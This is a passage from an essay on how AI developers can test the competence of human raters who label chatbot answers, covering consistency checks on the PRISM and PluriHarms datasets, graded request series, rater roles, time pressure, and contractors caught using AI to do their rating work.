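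Under one proposal, a developer can test a rater's consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it, showing two answers in the opposite order, or comparing the rater's scores on different items that involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, the proposal usually counts two scores as consistent if they are no more than 15 points apart.

Their first test used PRISM, the collection in which people rated their own conversations with chatbots. The researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%). Only 65 of those 136 pairs contained identical chatbot answers. In the others, the person may have had a good reason to prefer one answer. The researchers therefore looked closely at 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on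 average.

| Type | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

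The large share of non-attitudes is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used that category mainly when they couldn't imagine a reasonable preference about a case. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges therefore ended up there. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. The researchers also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the table doesn't show how common each type is among all ratings.

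### Rewording a dangerous request

The second test used PluriHarms, the graded prompts that Li and colleagues had 100 Americans score for harm. Nobody had rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and found seven pairs. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and thought one prompt was clearly worse in each of the other four.

A rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of the 673 comparisons (35.7%), but this overstates the problem because about 106 of those differences were in the direction the researchers considered correct. Their stricter count is more useful. For the equivalent pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. For the other pairs, they differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction in 7.9% of comparisons.

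One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to think of a view about harm that would justify both scores. Other pairs are less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues treated two questions about finding weaknesses in an app as equivalent, but one asks how a researcher would do it "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". A careful rater could consider the second riskier. One researcher made all these judgements, and the team acknowledges that someone else should check them.

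Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat would add $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters, because a rater who changes her answer 20% of the time on average will usually change between two and six answers in 20 repeats.

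The choice of repeated items also matters. Suppose a rater's threshold averages 5.2 and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the developer shows her request 5 on two days, there is a 45% chance that her answers differ. Another rater, whose threshold varies just as much around an average of 3, would call request 5 harmful almost every time. She would seem more consistent on this test, although she calls request 3 harmful only about half the time. On some theories of vagueness, changing one's answer to request 5 isn't a mistake. A fairer test repeats clear cases. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using such cases to learn how much attentive people's scores normally vary, and setting the limit for inconsistency accordingly.

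### Noise or a viewpoint?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. The original labels were often wrong if the filter removes only noise, but if it removes people with a particular view of harm, it has changed the standard for what counts as harmful.

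The 13.19 points are the difference in average score between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the whole pool's average by only about 6.6 points. To count flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters, each time labeling a prompt "harmful" if most of the five scored it above 50. According to the paper's appendix, the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the other half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is 11.3% of them. The two counts together make 18.7%, which may be where the reported figure comes from.

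A more serious doubt concerns what "inconsistent" means here. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of her scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores

A value near 1 means that her scores vary as much within a theme as they do across all the prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But harmless and harmful requests can belong to the same theme. A rater who scores the ten requests about Martin from 5 to 95 in order of cruelty, and does the same with ten requests about medicines, gets a value close to 1. Another rater, who gives 90 to everything about Martin and 10 to everything about medicines, gets a value of 0 and looks perfectly consistent, even though she gave the birthday card the same score as the joke about Martin's breakdown.

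This could explain why the "consistent" raters in PluriHarms gave higher harm scores. Some may have reacted to an alarming topic without noticing that a particular request was innocent, while raters who looked more closely gave lower and more varied scores. If so, the filter would remove some of the better judges.

Careless answers could produce the same pattern. If attentive raters average 65 on a set of prompts, a rater who moves the slider at random will average about 50. She will look lenient without holding a lenient view, and removing her would be right. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, ethnicity and politics barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't disproportionately remove any demographic group. It could still remove a viewpoint, since people in every group can be lenient.

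Showing the raters the same prompts again would help separate these explanations. A rater who gives low scores both times has a stable view, while one whose scores change a lot probably wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether their filter would improve a reward model. Until someone tests this, a developer that removes raters could publish its labels with and without them, so that others can see whether the removal changed what counts as harmful.

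A rater can also be consistent without understanding the question as the developer meant it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and would pass every repeat test. To find such differences, they recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, or checking statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups.

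### Checking the order of a series

The penumbral connections described earlier provide another check. The developer scatters the ten requests about Martin through a week's work, and a rater fails if they call one request harmful and a crueller one safe. Strict and lenient raters can both pass, but someone who labels at random passes only about 1% of the time.

Someone who answers "safe" to everything also passes, so the developer also needs to check the rater's answers on the clear cases. Careful raters will sometimes fail. With an average threshold of 5.5 and the same daily variation as before, a rater would call request 5 harmful and request 6 safe about one time in 40. One failure is weak evidence against a rater, but repeated failures across several series are hard to excuse.

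The test works only if everybody should put the requests in the same order. In one of the PluriHarms pairs, both prompts asked which household items people use to injure themselves, but one added that the user wanted to avoid the risks. The researchers considered this prompt less harmful, but 11.2% of raters went against this order. A rater who suspected that the user was hiding an intention to self-harm might reasonably disagree with the researchers.

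### Testing knowledge and reading reasons

A developer can test a rater's knowledge by asking what "woyane" meant in wartime posts, or what dose of a common drug is dangerous, and comparing the answers with independent records. The records serve the same purpose as the key in Hume's barrel, which confirmed what the wine tasters had said. Passing shows that a rater can recognise certain harms, but not where she should draw the line, as the disagreement between the three psychiatrists made clear.

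The developer can also test whether raters understand the guideline. The questions must be about cases the guideline clearly settles, such as whether it matters that Martin's manager will hear the joke. Asking whether chatbots should avoid harm would be pointless, because the word "harmful" already expresses disapproval. Hume similarly observed that people who recommend a virtue say little that its name doesn't already imply. The test is fair if it covers only what the guideline requires, because a rater who thinks the guideline is too strict can still answer correctly.

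Written reasons can show more about a rater's competence than a label does. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral experts need to know moral theory to advise non-experts. On this view, a rater who can't explain her label lacks part of what makes an expert useful to others. Some philosophers instead describe moral experts as people who reliably act well, whether or not they can explain why. For example, a retired nurse might sense that an answer would frighten a patient without being able to name a principle.

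A rater's reasons are most useful where a developer can check them. If a rater writes that request 6 is safe because Martin and the user are old friends, she has assumed a fact that the request doesn't contain. If she cites a rule that isn't in the guideline, she has misread it. But one rater may write that the joke would embarrass Martin in front of people he works with, and another may write that mild embarrassment is a normal part of office life. Both reasons are relevant, and neither contains an error. To decide which is better, the developer would need the same judgement about borderline cases that it was trying to test in the raters.

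### Different roles need different tests

The tests measure different abilities, so a rater who fails one may still suit another role. Coyne argues that gold labels are suited to testing raters in the proxy role. He thinks agreement between raters is a reasonable check on proxies and on people who supply evidence about facts, because both groups should converge on one standard. He considers neither test appropriate for raters who represent a community's views or have authority.

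| Role | What the rater needs to do well | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Predict the developer's answer | Gold labels, including borderline requests |
| Evidence about facts | Recognise and interpret relevant facts | Questions with independently known answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | Predict what its members think | Comparison with a survey |
| Authority | Understand what the panel is deciding | Questions about the task, but not about the verdict |

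The survey test avoids the circularity. Suppose a survey finds that 37% of people in pool A consider request 5 harmful. A rater who estimates 40% has judged the pool's views accurately, whatever she thinks of the joke herself. If the developer asks a representative sample instead, its members don't need to be good at predicting other people's opinions, but the developer should test whether the sample matches the population.

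Coyne describes three failures that occur when a developer confuses the roles. The first is self-defeat, in which parts of a project work against each other. If a developer recruits a representative panel from pool B and then screens it with the full ten-request gold test described earlier, the share who call request 5 harmful falls from 63% to 45%. The screening discards the public opinion that the developer paid to collect. The InstructGPT researchers avoided this particular mistake when they selected raters who agreed with them, because they openly wanted proxies.

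The second failure, fragmentation, occurs when vague instructions leave raters to follow different standards. A developer who relies on an agreement test would then blame the raters for the developer's own unclear instructions. Before dismissing anyone for low agreement, a developer should check whether the raters understood the task in the same way.

The third failure, misattribution, includes the false claims of independence mentioned earlier. If the developer in the example announced that a representative panel had found request 5 acceptable, it would be presenting its own standard as the public's. Outsiders who saw only the panel's original composition wouldn't notice. They would need to know which raters were removed, and for what answers, to check the claim.

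### Time, training and undisclosed AI use

Even a competent rater can produce poor labels under bad conditions. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a Guardian report based on interviews with ten current and former workers at a company that rates AI answers for Google. One said that having to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, caused her anxiety and panic attacks. A rater who passes a test without time pressure may do much worse at that pace, so developers should test raters under their actual working conditions.

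Unclear criteria remain a problem in recent projects. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user wants, and rate several possible answers. According to one instruction guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors may have had further guidance, but people can easily disagree about how much warmth is appropriate. The contractors sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked before, which could supply some of the facts missing from a request like number 6. They are also supposed to escalate possible safety concerns, so their ratings mostly concern the general quality of answers.

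A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors had dismissed several for using AI to do their work. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. The sources were anonymous. The report gives no count, so it doesn't show what share of ratings came from AI.

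A contractor who copies a chatbot's answers could pass many of the tests described here, because the chatbot would probably get the clear cases right and write fluent reasons. If three of seven raters use the same chatbot, the developer would believe it had seven independent opinions when it had at most five. Those three raters would need only one more vote for a majority, and Dawid and Skene's method would rate them as especially reliable because they agree so closely.

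Catching these raters raises the credentials problem again. Under the instructions Cox obtained, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and may not use AI detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Reviewers look for repeated words, certain punctuation and suspiciously quick work. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, since that would help people hide it. But this rule also makes it harder for someone who naturally writes that way to answer the accusation, and reviewers usually can't confirm that they were right.

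Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Repeated items would expose the random choices, but they would miss a rater who always picks the worst answer, because that rater is consistent. Comparisons with a clear right answer would expose both. A rater who chooses at random between two answers has only about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten such comparisons right.

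### What a developer can certify

A developer can test much of a rater's competence without first deciding whether request 5 is harmful. It can check that she labels the clear cases correctly, gives similar answers when those cases are reworded, and doesn't contradict herself across a graded series of requests. It can also test whether she knows the relevant facts and understands the guideline. These checks give the public reason to trust that she read the request and understood the task.

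Raters who pass a competence test can still have very different thresholds for calling a request harmful. If both pools take the test on requests 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, most raters in each will pass. Of those who pass, 36% from pool A and 57% from pool B call request 5 harmful, so the two majorities still disagree. Harder questions about facts or the guideline might remove more raters, but they wouldn't show which of the remaining thresholds is correct.

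A developer that prefers one of these certified pools can't justify the choice by saying that its members are more competent. It could instead say that they apply its published policy, that they represent the people who will use the chatbot, or that they come from the group most exposed to the harm. Martin could dispute any of these reasons without proving that he is a better judge of jokes than the raters.
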